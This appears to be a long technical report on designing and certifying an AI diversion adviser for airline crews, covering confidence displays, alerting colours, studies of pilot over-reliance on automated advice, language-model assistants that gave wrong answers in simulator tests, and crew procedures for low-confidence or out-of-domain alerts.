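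The figures must not change faster than pilots can follow. Taylor found that software reassesses its situation several times a second and that designers have to slow the display down. Simple averaging does this, but it also delays important changes. Suppose a snow report cuts confidence in an airport from 96% to 60%, and the adviser displays the average of the last five minutes. The crew would see 89% after one minute, 82% after two, and 60% only after five. The designer should smooth small changes in the forecast and show the effect of a new report or an aircraft fault immediately.

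### Flagging or withholding a doubtful output

If the adviser hid every recommendation below a confidence threshold, the remaining ones would be more reliable. If an 80% threshold removed all 200 changing-weather cases from the 1,000 test diversions, reliability would rise from 92% to 97%. The crew would avoid 56 bad recommendations but lose 144 good ones, all in the weather where crews most need help.

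Hiding a recommendation can also mislead pilots. If they don't see the nearest airport on the list, they may assume that the adviser had rated it unusable, when its confidence was only slightly below the threshold. A crew whose aircraft has a serious fault must land somewhere, and if the best airport available has a 60% chance of being usable, they need to know that it is the best. In most cases, it is therefore better to keep the airport on the list and flag the doubt.

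Users also resist losing information. In *Effects of Reliability Indicators on Usage*, ten specialists in digital tools for construction tried two versions of a decision aid for planning a renovation. They said they needed access to all the information to make their own decisions. A building project allows more time than a diversion, but the pilots' associations have similarly demanded to see how a system selects its options.

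The case for withholding confidence figures is much stronger outside the design domain. After two hydraulic faults, no test supports the adviser's percentages or its ranking of airports, and a flag beside "94%" would leave a persuasive number on the screen. The adviser should remove the percentages and the ranking, list the airports by flight time with their weather and runway lengths, and state why the display changed. An empty screen would be worse because it would remove facts that are still correct.

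The record of what the crew saw complicates the choice of what to display. An airline pilot in a 2022 study said he could show a court a screenshot of officially certified advice to defend his decision. By the same logic, a flagged recommendation with 60% confidence could be used against a captain who followed it, even if every alternative was worse. The recording should therefore include the whole list of options.

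### Pilots who want a guarantee

*Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains the most direct objection to confidence displays. The researchers showed three experienced pilots two mock-ups of a diversion assistant, using a scenario in which a passenger has a heart attack. One mock-up listed the surrounding airports in a table and marked values that needed attention, such as an approaching storm. The other ranked the airports by criteria the pilot had chosen and used colour to show how likely each airport was to meet each criterion.

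All three pilots said they would use such a system only if they could rely on it. They were unwilling to judge during an emergency how far to trust it. One said the system would then occupy him "more than taking the decision myself". When the researchers asked what the pilots would do if the best-rated airport lay in a no-fly zone that the system did not account for, another pilot replied that a system with so much influence on their decisions must recognise such things.

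Three pilots are too few to represent the profession, and Storath and colleagues describe the study as work in progress with only a loose analysis. But the objection makes sense, because a confidence figure gives the crew another judgement to make when they have the least time for it. If they have to check everything anyway, the adviser hasn't saved them any work.

Developers cannot guarantee that a recommended airport will be usable, because they cannot guarantee what the wind will be in half an hour. But much of what the pilots asked for is easier to provide. They wanted complete, recent and valid information, and showed little interest in how the algorithm used it. A developer can make the system show the source and age of each report, mark missing data and recalculate when the fuel consumption changes. The two airline pilots also said that they never trust anything blindly and always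 check it, but they objected to having to assess the AI itself during an emergency.

Most of that assessment is best done beforehand. Storath and colleagues call this expectation management, meaning that designers make the system's role and limits clear. Regular use would help too. One of the airline pilots, who recalled four or five diversions in twelve years, said he would need to use the system in everyday situations to be able to use it in abnormal ones. Pilots look for possible landing sites throughout a flight, so they could compare the adviser's figures with their own view during every cruise. If a passenger then fell ill, they would already know that the adviser tends to be right in settled weather and is less reliable near a front.

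Preparation can't cover everything, because a fault may take the aircraft outside the design domain just as the emergency begins. If the display removes the confidence percentages at that point, the crew doesn't have to decide how much to trust them.

The pilots seemed to prefer the table with marked values to the ranking. If larger studies confirm this, a supplier should consider whether the adviser needs to rank airports.

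### Colours, priorities and nuisance alerts

CS 25.1322, the European rule on flight crew alerting for large aeroplanes, limits how a display can draw attention to uncertainty. It sorts alerts by how urgently the crew must notice them and respond. The examples in the last column are suggestions for the diversion adviser.

| Alert | When it applies | Colour | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate awareness and immediate response | Red | None |
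| Caution | Immediate awareness and a response afterwards | Amber or yellow | The runway closes at the airport the crew have turned towards |
| Advisory | Awareness, and perhaps a response afterwards | Any except red or green | A second fault puts the ranking outside the design domain before the crew have chosen |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. An advisory needs no sound, so the crew may overlook it. But issuing a caution every time the AI is uncertain would interrupt them for matters that can wait.

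A low confidence figure is ordinary information rather than an alert, but the rule still affects its colour because it requires designers to limit red, amber and yellow outside alerting, so that real alerts keep their meaning. Many research displays would have trouble meeting this requirement. Spain and Bliss used red for high confidence, Villavicencio and colleagues for high uncertainty, and the ranked mock-up for criteria that an airport would not meet. None of these uses matches the meaning of red in an alert, which is that the pilot must act immediately.

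The rule bars green only for alerts, but green has a different drawback, because on a flight deck it usually means that all is normal. One pilot in the mock-up study thought green criteria could lead to overtrust, and another said that seeing a lot of green for his chosen airport would give him a good feeling. White text for every percentage avoids both problems.

EASA's guidance on the rule distinguishes false alerts, which are caused by a failure of the alerting system, from nuisance alerts, which are inappropriate or unnecessary even though the system is working as designed. An alert from the adviser's domain monitor about an unusual but harmless winter evening is a nuisance alert. The rule requires designers to minimise the effects of both kinds but sets no maximum rate, so the applicant has to justify one.

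The likelihood that an alert is true depends heavily on when it is raised. In the earlier example, 9% of the monitor's alerts were true across all uses, but 83% were true when crews were diverting because of severe weather or a fault. The adviser could show a plain status line while the crew browse airports in the cruise, and raise an advisory only once they have started a diversion. Crews would get far fewer nuisance alerts and could still check the status at any time.

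The rule also requires an alert to disappear once its cause has gone. If designers keep a crosswind alert on for five minutes after the forecast improves, to stop it from flickering, they must therefore argue that the condition has not reliably ended before then.

### Two displays for the diversion adviser

Suppose the planned destination has closed and a front is crossing the region. The adviser finds three airports, with 72% confidence in A, 69% in B and 61% in C.

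The poor display is headed "AI confidence" and shows A at 72.4% in green, B at 68.9% in amber and C at 61.3% in red. The decimals change every second. A button marked "Why?" opens a list of factors: weather, runway and fuel. After a second hydraulic fault, the list stays on the screen with new percentages.

The heading does not specify what the confidence refers to, and the decimals make A look better than B when the difference is too small to matter. Coloring A green makes it look safe, although 28 in 100 such airports will turn out to be unusable. The list of factors would be the same on any night. The screen also does not show that a single radio call about the wind could settle the main question.

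The better display has the heading "Chance that the airport is usable on arrival", with all text in white.

| Airport | Chance | Flight time | Main doubt | Age of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 24 min | Crosswind 12 to 32 knots, limit 25; forecast up 6 knots in 30 minutes | 12 min |
| B | 70% | 31 min | Visibility 400 to 1,500 metres, minimum 550 | 8 min |
| C | 60% | 38 min | Snow may raise landing distance to 2,700 metres, runway 2,500 | 35 min |

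A and B now have the same figure, and A comes first because the flight is shorter. The crew can ask A for the latest wind and watch whether it approaches 25 knots. They can also see that the report for C is old and that its runway would be too short in snow. A line below the table reads "Inside design domain". After a second hydraulic fault, the line changes to "No ranking: two hydraulic faults", the chances disappear and the airports remain in order of flight time. The main-doubt column goes back to showing only weather and runway data, because there is no longer test evidence for the model's landing distances.

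This display is still only a proposal, and naming one main doubt may stop crews from looking for others. The applicant should test it with pilots in simulated diversions, including some in which the top-ranked airport is wrong for a reason the table does not show. Price recommends testing any confidence display against a control group that has none, so here the control crews would see the same table without the column of chances. If the control crews choose airports just as well, the applicant should leave that column out.

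## How pilots respond when the advice is wrong

To study how pilots respond to wrong advice, researchers plant errors in the advice and count how many pilots follow them. They also need a comparison group that gets no advice, because some pilots would make the same mistake on their own.

### False and missing cues

Mosier and colleagues (1998) looked for automation bias in pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, which have electronic screens in place of most dials. In their flight scenarios, pilots could make errors of commission by following false automated cues, or errors of omission by missing problems that the automation did not report. The researchers also made some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect.

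In one study, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were significantly more likely to check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors. This difference emerged from a later look at the results and was not created by the experiment, so it doesn't prove that feeling accountable prevents errors. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to avoid errors. Reminding captains that they are responsible for every diversion may therefore change very little.

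When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" cues that had never been there but that they would have expected to see. A crew that diverted to a snow-covered airport might sincerely recall a report of a clear runway. An applicant who tests the diversion adviser should therefore record what was on the screen and which pages the pilots opened, rather than rely on their accounts of what they checked.

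These findings come from conventional automation. A pilot can check a false engine warning against the other engine instruments, but a bad ranking of airports is harder to check.

### Being told the problem or being told what to do

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared a status display, which shows the icing condition, such as where ice has formed, with a command display, which shows the pilot which action to take. Three groups of nine pilots flew with the status display, the command display, or neither. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilot was familiar with the icing condition, when the icing began, and whether the autopilot was in use.

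Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the icing, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid. The drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

A likely reason is that a pilot using a status display still has to decide how to recover. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail may notice, while deciding, that the aircraft isn't behaving as it would with tail ice. A pilot given a command doesn't have to make that decision, and so is less likely to notice the error. Wrong advice is even harder to recognize in unfamiliar conditions, where pilots most need help but have less knowledge to check the advice against.

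How accurate an aid has to be depends on the size of this loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots handle 60% of approaches well without an aid, 80% with accurate advice and 30% with inaccurate advice. Accurate advice then adds 20 percentage points and inaccurate advice subtracts 30, so the aid helps overall only if it is right more than 30 ÷ (20 + 30), or 60%, of the time. If the aid words its advice as commands, and inaccurate commands cut good handling to 10%, the loss is 50 points and the threshold rises to 50 ÷ (20 + 50), or about 71%. Two aids with the same algorithm can therefore need different accuracy if they word their output differently.

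The comparison applies fairly directly to the diversion adviser. Its columns for wind, runway and report age are status information, while its ranking is closer to a command, although the crew can still choose a different airport. However, the groups of nine were small, and pilots had to respond to icing much faster than they would have to choose an airport.

### A diversion assistant that ignored traffic

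Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested something much closer to the diversion adviser. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines and gave each of them one of four versions of a diversion assistant on a tablet:

- **No AI:** once an emergency begins, a map and a table show the surrounding airports with their weather, runways, flight times and the fuel that would remain.
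- **Recommendations:** the system sorts the same table by its own score, recommends up to three airports, and marks unmet criteria in yellow or red.
- **Continuous support:** the table is available throughout the flight and marks possible problems in yellow or red, but the system never recommends an airport.
- **Both:** pilots get continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

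Each group had eight pilots, and all of them flew the same three scenarios in the same order. The system scored airports using a weighted sum that the researchers had tuned by hand, not machine learning. The sum included so many criteria that pilots would have struggled to work out why the system recommended a particular airport, so it is a fair stand-in for an opaque model. However, it can't show how pilots would react to the stranger errors of a trained network.

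The system gave the wrong advice in the third scenario. Hamburg airport closed because of a power cut about an hour before a flight from Egypt was due to land there. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But it did not account for traffic, and in the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up with other diverted flights.

Zhang and colleagues told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table, and encouraged them to think further. If a pilot brought up traffic, the researchers replied that Hanover was running out of capacity. The pilots then chose as follows.

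| Version | Chose Hanover | Avoided it because of traffic | Avoided it for other reasons | One-sided p against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 | 2 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 | 0 | 0.28 |

The p value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the version had no effect. Only recommendations without continuous support had a p value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

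The researchers counted a pilot as over-relying on the system only if the pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic. Choosing Hanover was not enough, because a real captain could ask air traffic control, learn that Hanover still had room, and sensibly go there. In this experiment, however, every pilot who considered traffic heard that Hanover was filling up and went elsewhere, so the number who chose Hanover is the same as the number counted as over-relying. The measure fits the group without AI awkwardly, because one pilot in that group also overlooked traffic but had no advice to rely on.

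The result is weaker than "six against one" suggests. Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39, which includes 1, meaning no effect. A standard correction for three comparisons would also raise the p value from 0.02 to about 0.06. Two of the seven pilots who avoided Hanover without AI did so because Berlin was closer, and didn't mention traffic. If we count the pilots who didn't mention traffic, whichever airport they chose, the totals are three of eight without AI and six of eight with recommendations, and the same one-sided test gives a p value of about 0.16.

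The pilots' spoken reasoning makes the result more convincing. Of the eight pilots who had recommendations alone, five considered the recommended airports, and none of those five thought of traffic. The other three ignored the recommendations and looked for their own options, and two of them thought of traffic. One pilot in the group with both kinds of support described the temptation to follow the advice: "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover."

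Zhang and colleagues call this backward reasoning. The pilot starts from a proposed answer and looks for objections to it, instead of working from the situation towards an answer. Many airlines teach FOR-DEC (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check), but a recommendation encourages pilots to start near the decision step. They may carefully check every column for Hanover and still miss traffic, because there is no column for it.

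The team had hoped that continuous support would counter this by getting pilots to think about nearby airports before anything went wrong. The lower count in the group with both kinds of support fits that idea, but chance could easily produce a difference of three against six (p is again about 0.16). The explanation also fits this scenario badly, because most pilots had used the quiet part of the flight to prepare for an urgent landing. That preparation helped little when they had plenty of time and wanted an airport near Hamburg.

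Some of the bad influence came from colour rather than from the recommendation. Berlin and several other airports had slightly wet runways, with braking action of "medium to good", and the system marked this in red. Pilots without AI dismissed the braking action in a few words or didn't mention it. Many pilots who saw the red marks agreed that the braking was fine but still found the marks hard to ignore. One of them looked at Hanover because of the marks, although he had received no recommendation. A warning about something true but unimportant can push pilots towards a worse airport.

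### When following the advice is not over-reliance

The second scenario shows why a control group is needed. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the system favoured Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist this advice, because four other pilots had told them beforehand that they would rather go to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife. In the experiment, all 24 pilots with an AI version chose Casablanca. Seven of the eight pilots without AI also chose it, so the agreement alone doesn't show blind trust in the system.

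Fourteen pilots said they would normally prefer Faro, but they went to Casablanca because it was about ten minutes closer and the passenger was in danger. An applicant who tested only crews with the adviser could easily mistake this agreement with its advice for automation bias. The applicant could also make the opposite mistake if crews reject advice for reasons that would have led them to another airport anyway.

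In the first two scenarios, where the system performed as intended, the advice helped pilots decide faster but hardly changed which airport they chose. After an engine failure on a flight from Geneva, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner on average than pilots without AI, and pilots with both recommendations and continuous support decided 119 seconds sooner. In the medical emergency, recommendations alone saved no time because pilots had to check them. Pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner than pilots with recommendations alone. Pilots with continuous support had often settled on Casablanca in advance, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. The 85-second and 82-second savings were significant only at the looser 10% level. When Hamburg closed, no version saved a significant amount of time.

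The study has other limitations. Thirty of the 32 pilots were first officers, and all worked alone, without a colleague who might have mentioned the traffic. The team put an easy case first to build trust, so the pilots had just seen the system perform well. That order is realistic, since a good system is usually right, but the study therefore can't show how pilots respond when the system's first advice is wrong. The team also had an interest in the outcome, because continuous support came from Zhang's earlier research and one author works for Airbus Defence and Space.

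### Language-model assistants

A language model can give wrong advice fluently, and pilots can ask it about anything, including matters on which nobody has tested it. *A Pilot Study*, a 2025 workshop paper by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, reports two simulated crashes after such advice. Its 23 volunteers flew a single-engine Beech G36 in a desktop simulator. The researchers modelled both scenarios on real accidents and set them at a mountain airport in Colorado.

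Eleven of the volunteers could ask questions, by voice or in writing, of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model. A retrieval system supplied it with passages from the aircraft's manuals, runway information and instructional videos. The others had LISA, a program the researchers built, which monitors the flight, compares it with past accidents and issues short warnings without being asked.

In the first scenario, the engine was not producing full power at take-off, and the only safe response was to stop. The sign was an engine speed of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. All the pilots with the language model took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident.

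In the second scenario, the engine worked normally, but the aircraft was at maximum weight in thin, hot air. The handbook called for take-off with the flaps up, contrary to what most pilots learn in training aircraft. Nine of the 11 pilots with the language model had stopped using it. The other two got wrong information about the flaps, set them accordingly and crashed. According to Arnold and colleagues, the answer confirmed what most pilots already believed and so removed a doubt that might have saved them.

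That mechanism is plausible and worrying, but the experiment doesn't show that the advice caused the crashes. Seven of the 11 pilots in that group crashed, at least five of them without consulting the model. If the model had made no difference, the chance that two pilots picked at random from the 11 had both crashed would be about 38% (7/11 × 6/10). No group flew without an assistant, so the experiment can't show how many pilots would crash in these scenarios unaided.

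LISA's success is also little evidence of how pilots respond to wrong advice, because the researchers don't report a case in which LISA gave any. LISA differed from the language model in several ways: it spoke first, kept its messages short, read the aircraft's instruments and drew on reports of similar accidents, so the comparison can't show which of these helped. Three authors work for the company Dynamic Object Language Labs, and the funders included several US defence programmes. The results cover only pilots who agreed to fly in these conditions, although refusing would have been a safe choice. Most volunteers held private licences, so they were less experienced than an airline crew.

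The language model had access to the right manuals and still gave the wrong flap setting, which may be the most useful detail for designing an adviser. Retrieval gives a model relevant text but doesn't ensure that the model follows it. If the assistant displayed the handbook page, the pilot could see "flaps up" directly.

Larger flight tests have begun. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, January 2026), an article from Stanford's news service, describes an assistant that runs on an iPad and searches manuals and checklists. Its developers tested it themselves in a full-motion simulator at Stanford. Then 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a real Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without it. The aim was to measure workload, decision-making and how pilots diagnosed obscure faults.

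The team was still analysing the results when the article appeared. Beach reports extensive work to reduce invented answers but mentions no test in which the assistant was made to give wrong answers. The trial may show whether the assistant helps when it works, but it would need planted errors to show whether pilots notice its mistakes.

The developers' main argument is that the assistant can give guidance within seconds, while a pilot would have to leaf through several documents. But if checking a five-second answer in the manual takes a minute, a pilot who checks every answer saves little time. Skipping the checks exposes the pilot to every error. The assistant can save time safely only if its answers are also quick to check, for example because the relevant line of the checklist appears with the answer.

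### Whether explanations help pilots reject bad advice

NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory studied how explanations affect pilots' trust in a planner that recommends airports and runways in emergencies. In *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) gave 12 commercial pilots the planner's recommendations with three levels of explanation. The lowest level showed basic information about the flight and the airports, the next added an estimate of the risk, and the highest added the reasons for that estimate. Pilots trusted the planner most when they saw the reasons.

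In some scenarios, pilots had information that the planner lacked. This comes close to a test of wrong advice, since a recommendation can be sensible given the planner's data but poor given the pilot's. Ho and colleagues compared the pilots' ranking of the options with the planner's ranking and with one by experts. The comparison with experts is the important one for safety, because a pilot whose ranking moves closer to the planner's when the planner lacks relevant information has become more trusting but less accurate.

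In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested a later version of the planner in a more realistic setting. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground dispatchers and had to find airports for six aircraft at a time, under time pressure. Each pilot handled 36 diversions over six scenarios. The best airport offered an 80% to 100% chance of landing at the first attempt for half of the aircraft, and a 40% to 65% chance for the other half.

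More explanation made pilots trust the AI more and agree with it more often. It also made them look less often at the weather broadcasts and approach charts behind a recommendation and explore fewer alternatives. Pilots did check more when the risk was high, so they had not stopped paying attention.

Sadler and colleagues interpret their results as confirming that transparency helps people rely on automated recommendations. That conclusion holds only if the recommendations are sound. In this experiment, the planner always recommended the best option its algorithm could find, so agreeing with it always counted as the right response. If the planner had used an outdated runway report, pilots who checked less would have been less likely to find the error. The study shows that explanations change how much pilots check, but it does not establish whether they would still check when a recommendation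 needs it.

Pilots also need reasons to accept good advice that goes against their habits. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier simulator test of the planner in which many pilots preferred long runways, even when a shorter one had better weather and wind. Those who chose poor diversions to get a longer runway tended to crash fatally. This test is the best argument for explanations in the NASA work, because a clear statement of the risk might have changed those pilots' minds.

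In newer research from spaceflight, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) set out to compare how different explanations affect performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference in a simulator (*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*). These are sensible measures, but an average performance score can hide how explanations affect people's responses to wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow it in 95% of cases instead of 80%, whether it is right or wrong. If following good advice and rejecting bad advice both count as success, performance rises from 74% to 86%, even though people now follow 95% of the wrong advice. Evaluations of the diversion adviser should therefore always report results separately for right and wrong recommendations.

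*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, a study of AI-assisted fault diagnosis in spacecraft, is more encouraging. Participants performed significantly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the most detailed explanations were particularly helpful in those cases. Uncertainty is different from error, though, because advice about an ambiguous fault can be correct. The recommendation of Hanover was wrong even though every figure in the table looked clear.

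An explanation helps pilots reject advice only if it contains something they can recognise as wrong. If the adviser ranks an airport first and gives the reason "runway dry, reported 40 minutes ago", a crew who have just heard another pilot report snow there can see the mistake. In the Hanover scenario, an explanation would have cited acceptable weather, a suitable runway and enough fuel, all of which were true. The recommendations did come with coloured marks showing how each airport met the criteria, and six of the eight pilots still chose Hanover.

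To avoid that type of error, pilots need to know what the system leaves out. More than half of the pilots in the diversion study asked what its evaluations included, such as whether the fuel figure allowed for the final reserve. Only three wondered why it had given a certain recommendation. A line such as "Traffic not considered" beside the ranking would answer the more common question. The briefing before the experiment made the same point in general terms but did not prevent the error, so the reminder probably has to name the missing factor and appear when pilots are choosing. Such reminders cannot cover factors that the developers never thought of.

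### The forms of advice that fail least badly

Wrong commands seem to do the most damage, judging by the evidence from icing, and wrong recommendations do more damage than a plain table of facts. A wrong fact can still mislead pilots, but it leaves them to combine it with everything else they know. Highlighting falls between the table and the recommendations, and its effect depends on whether the highlighted facts matter. A language model's direct answer to a question about flaps is effectively a command, while the handbook page is information that the pilot can interpret. This ranking comes from studies of small groups doing different tasks, and no single experiment has compared all these forms.

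A plain table does the least harm when the advice is wrong, but it is not always the best choice because it also gives less help when the advice is right. Suppose that in 40 of 1,000 diversions, the top-ranked airport is unsuitable for a reason the crew could discover. At the rates in the Hanover scenario, crews with recommendations would choose that airport 30 times, and crews with only the table would choose it five times. To outweigh that difference, the recommendations would have to prevent more than 25 mistakes in the other 960 diversions, or about one in 38. Crews may not make that many mistakes in ordinary diversions with good data and plenty of time. They could make far more with a damaged aircraft in bad weather, and the NASA planner generally led to quicker and better decisions in very poor weather.

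For the diversion adviser, this favours keeping the table open during the cruise and ranking the airports only after the crew have started a diversion. The crew would then have their own view to compare with the ranking. Some pilots in the diversion study wanted to see recommendations only after they had made a decision. One compared this with good practice between colleagues, because a captain who states a preference first may get agreement instead of a second opinion.

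The adviser should also present its first choice as one option in a list and avoid wording such as "Divert to A". In the table, it should mark only problems that could rule out an airport, because marking a harmless wet runway in red was enough to draw pilots towards Hanover.

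## Writing crew procedures for low confidence and domain alerts

The message "No ranking: two hydraulic faults" gives a crew a reason to stop using the diversion adviser, but they still have to choose an airport. EXP-18 therefore calls for procedures that cover the monitors' outputs. For each signal, the procedure should fix:

- the trigger, meaning exactly what the crew see or hear
- the immediate action
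- an independent source to check
- who checks and who decides
- the time allowed
- the fallback if the check fails or time runs out
- the condition for using the adviser again

An instruction such as "use with caution" settles none of these. Crews already have different procedures for doubtful navigation signals, doubtful airspeed and collision warnings.

### Loss of satellite-navigation integrity

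A satellite receiver compares its protection level, the upper bound on its position error, with the alert limit for the approach. Blanch et al. (2012) give the vertical limits for two types of approach. If pilots may descend to 250 feet before they have to see the runway, the limit is 50 metres, and the equipment must alert them within 6 seconds if the error exceeds that limit. For a descent to 200 feet, the limit is 35 metres. A receiver with a vertical protection level of 40 metres can therefore support the first approach but not the second.

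The procedure links each loss of accuracy to an action, so pilots don't have to interpret the 40 metres. Garmin's *Loss of SBAS* lists what to do when a receiver loses the correction signals that improve its accuracy. On an approach that uses only lateral guidance, the pilot continues. If the approach also uses vertical guidance and the signals disappear before the final approach fix, where the last descent begins, the pilot acknowledges a message and continues with lateral guidance alone.

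Receivers can also check the satellites against one another, which takes at least five satellites, or six to exclude a faulty one. According to Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* (2026), the pilot must abandon the approach if this check is unavailable as the aircraft crosses the final approach fix. The system in Garmin's *Loss of Integrity* shows an "UNABLE RNP" message as the aircraft approaches the fix, then a message to abort if the problem persists as the aircraft passes it.

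The diversion adviser's procedure can depend on the stage of flight in the same way. A low confidence figure needs little action while the crew are looking through airports in the cruise, but they need to resolve the doubt before they commit to one. However, the adviser has no equivalent of the protection level. Its domain monitor shows whether the test evidence applies, but not how large the error could be.

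### Unreliable airspeed

Aircraft measure airspeed with Pitot tubes, which ice, insects or dust can block. In Airbus's safety magazine, Barthe (2007) describes the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Pilots start it as soon as they doubt the airspeed or get a relevant alert, so they don't have to wait for the equipment to detect the fault. If the flight is in danger, they first set a pitch angle and thrust from memory. For two Airbus types, the training slides *A340 Unreliable Speed Indication* give climb thrust with the nose 10 degrees up below about 10,000 feet and 5 degrees up above that. Once the aircraft is safe, the pilots level off and work out which instruments they can still use, and if none gives a reliable speed, they fly without one.

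This order keeps the aircraft safe before anyone knows what is wrong. For the diversion adviser, the equivalent is keeping a usable airport within reach while the crew investigate.

The right cross-check depends on the fault. Barthe shows that a blocked Pitot tube falsifies the airspeed but not the altitude, whereas a blocked static port, which measures the surrounding air pressure, falsifies both. Comparing the airspeed displays with one another may not reveal the error, because they can all agree and still be wrong.

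A crew may recognise a problem and still not start the procedure. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the investigators' finding that, before the 2009 crash, the copilots identified and announced the loss of speed indications. It also reports that neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure after ice blocked the Pitot tubes. When the AI adviser gives a low-confidence or domain alert, a crew member should therefore call for the procedure by name.

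### Why collision-avoidance advisories are a poor model

An airborne collision avoidance system can issue a resolution advisory, which directs the pilots to climb, descend or change their vertical speed. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires them to follow it immediately, even if a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

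Strict obedience makes sense because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their advisories so that one climbs while the other descends. If one crew disobey, both aircraft may climb or both may descend. Learmount describes a Boeing 767 pilot who followed a controller's instruction to climb despite an advisory to descend, while the pilot of a converging Airbus A319 was correctly following an advisory to climb. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

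No other aircraft relies on a crew's decision to divert to airport A. The crew also usually have minutes to check the advice, whereas a pilot facing a collision has seconds. EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014) explains that collision avoidance works independently of the navigation systems and autopilot. The adviser, however, depends on forecasts and reports that may be wrong or out of date. Collision-avoidance systems sometimes give unnecessary alerts, but the crew can return to their cleared height once the conflict is over, whereas a crew who divert to an unsuitable airport may not have enough fuel to reach another.

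The traffic display that accompanies these advisories is a better model. According to the *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016), pilots may use it to look for other aircraft but must not manoeuvre based on it. For each traffic symbol, the bulletin lists the permitted action and the required report to the controller. A low-confidence figure should similarly prompt a specific check but not determine the choice of airport.

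### What crews do when two sources disagree

Checking the adviser often means comparing two plausible sources. Bliss, Fallon and colleagues (2005) studied this for NASA in *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather*. They recruited 15 two-pilot airline crews but analysed only 12, because the simulator and weather display were not synchronised for the other three. Each crew flew a simulated round trip between New York and Miami, with three weather events in each direction.

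At 160, 80, 40 and 20 nautical miles from each event, the crew saw an image from the aircraft's own radar and one from NEXRAD, a network of ground radars whose images reach the cockpit by datalink. The weather appeared on both images or on only one. The crew had three and a half minutes to say whether they would change course, but the aircraft stayed on its route whatever they decided. Two airline captains wrote the answer key, putting safety first, then passenger comfort, then economy.

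The crews were right in 171 of 288 decisions (59%), but their average confidence was between 87 and 93 out of 100, depending on which images showed weather. The answer key also considered comfort and economy, so a wrong answer was not always dangerous. Still, a crew's confidence is a weak test of whether they have resolved a conflict between sources.

The crews trusted the onboard radar more than NEXRAD. When only the onboard radar showed weather, then as they got closer, they became more confident in changing course. When only NEXRAD showed weather, their confidence in changing course stayed low at every distance. Some said they favoured the onboard radar because its sensors are on the aircraft.

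It is unclear whether this preference helped. Bliss and colleagues conclude that it led to some wrong decisions when only NEXRAD showed weather. But in their statistical analysis, the odds of a correct decision were about four times as high in those cases as when both images showed weather, and about half as high when only the onboard radar did. Crews can do well overall in one condition and still make some mistakes there, but these results can't support a general rule about which radar to believe. The analysis also treated the 288 decisions as independent, although Bliss and colleagues note that a crew who chose wrongly at 160 miles were likely to stay wrong.

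The odds of a correct decision were about half as high when the pilots talked a lot, possibly because they talked more about difficult cases. Besides telling the crew to discuss and decide, the adviser's procedure should therefore specify which source settles each question and when to check again.

### The procedure for the diversion adviser

In every case, the pilot flying concentrates on the aircraft. The pilot monitoring, who handles the radio and checklists, reads out the signal, calls the procedure by name and makes the check. The captain decides, whichever role he or she has. The crew also calculate a deadline for each airport:

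Deadline = minutes of fuel above the reserve − flight time − 5 minutes for delays on arrival

In the table below, high confidence means 80% or more. This threshold and the time limits are examples, and an earlier airport deadline overrides any time limit.

| Status and confidence | Trigger | Immediate action | Independent check | Time allowed | Fallback | Use the ranking again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
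| Inside, high | First airport at 80% or more | Start the routine cross-check | Current conditions and capacity, by radio | 3 minutes | Check the next airport | No restriction |
| Inside, low | First airport below 80% | Call "Adviser low" and keep two airports open | Latest value of the main doubt, from the control tower | 4 minutes | Airport with the widest known margins | When the adviser has processed the new report |
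| Outside, high before the alert | "No ranking" | Call "Adviser out" and disregard the earlier figure | Landing distance from the aircraft manual, weather from the towers | 7 minutes, including the fault checklist | Longest runway with acceptable weather | When the status is "inside" again, but never on this flight after an excluded aircraft fault |
| Outside, low before the alert | "No ranking" | Call "Adviser out" and reconsider airports already rejected | As above | As above | As above | As above |
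| Unknown, any figure | Missing report or failed monitor | Call "Adviser out" | The missing fact, by radio | 2 minutes | Follow the rows for "outside" | When the monitor works and shows "inside" |

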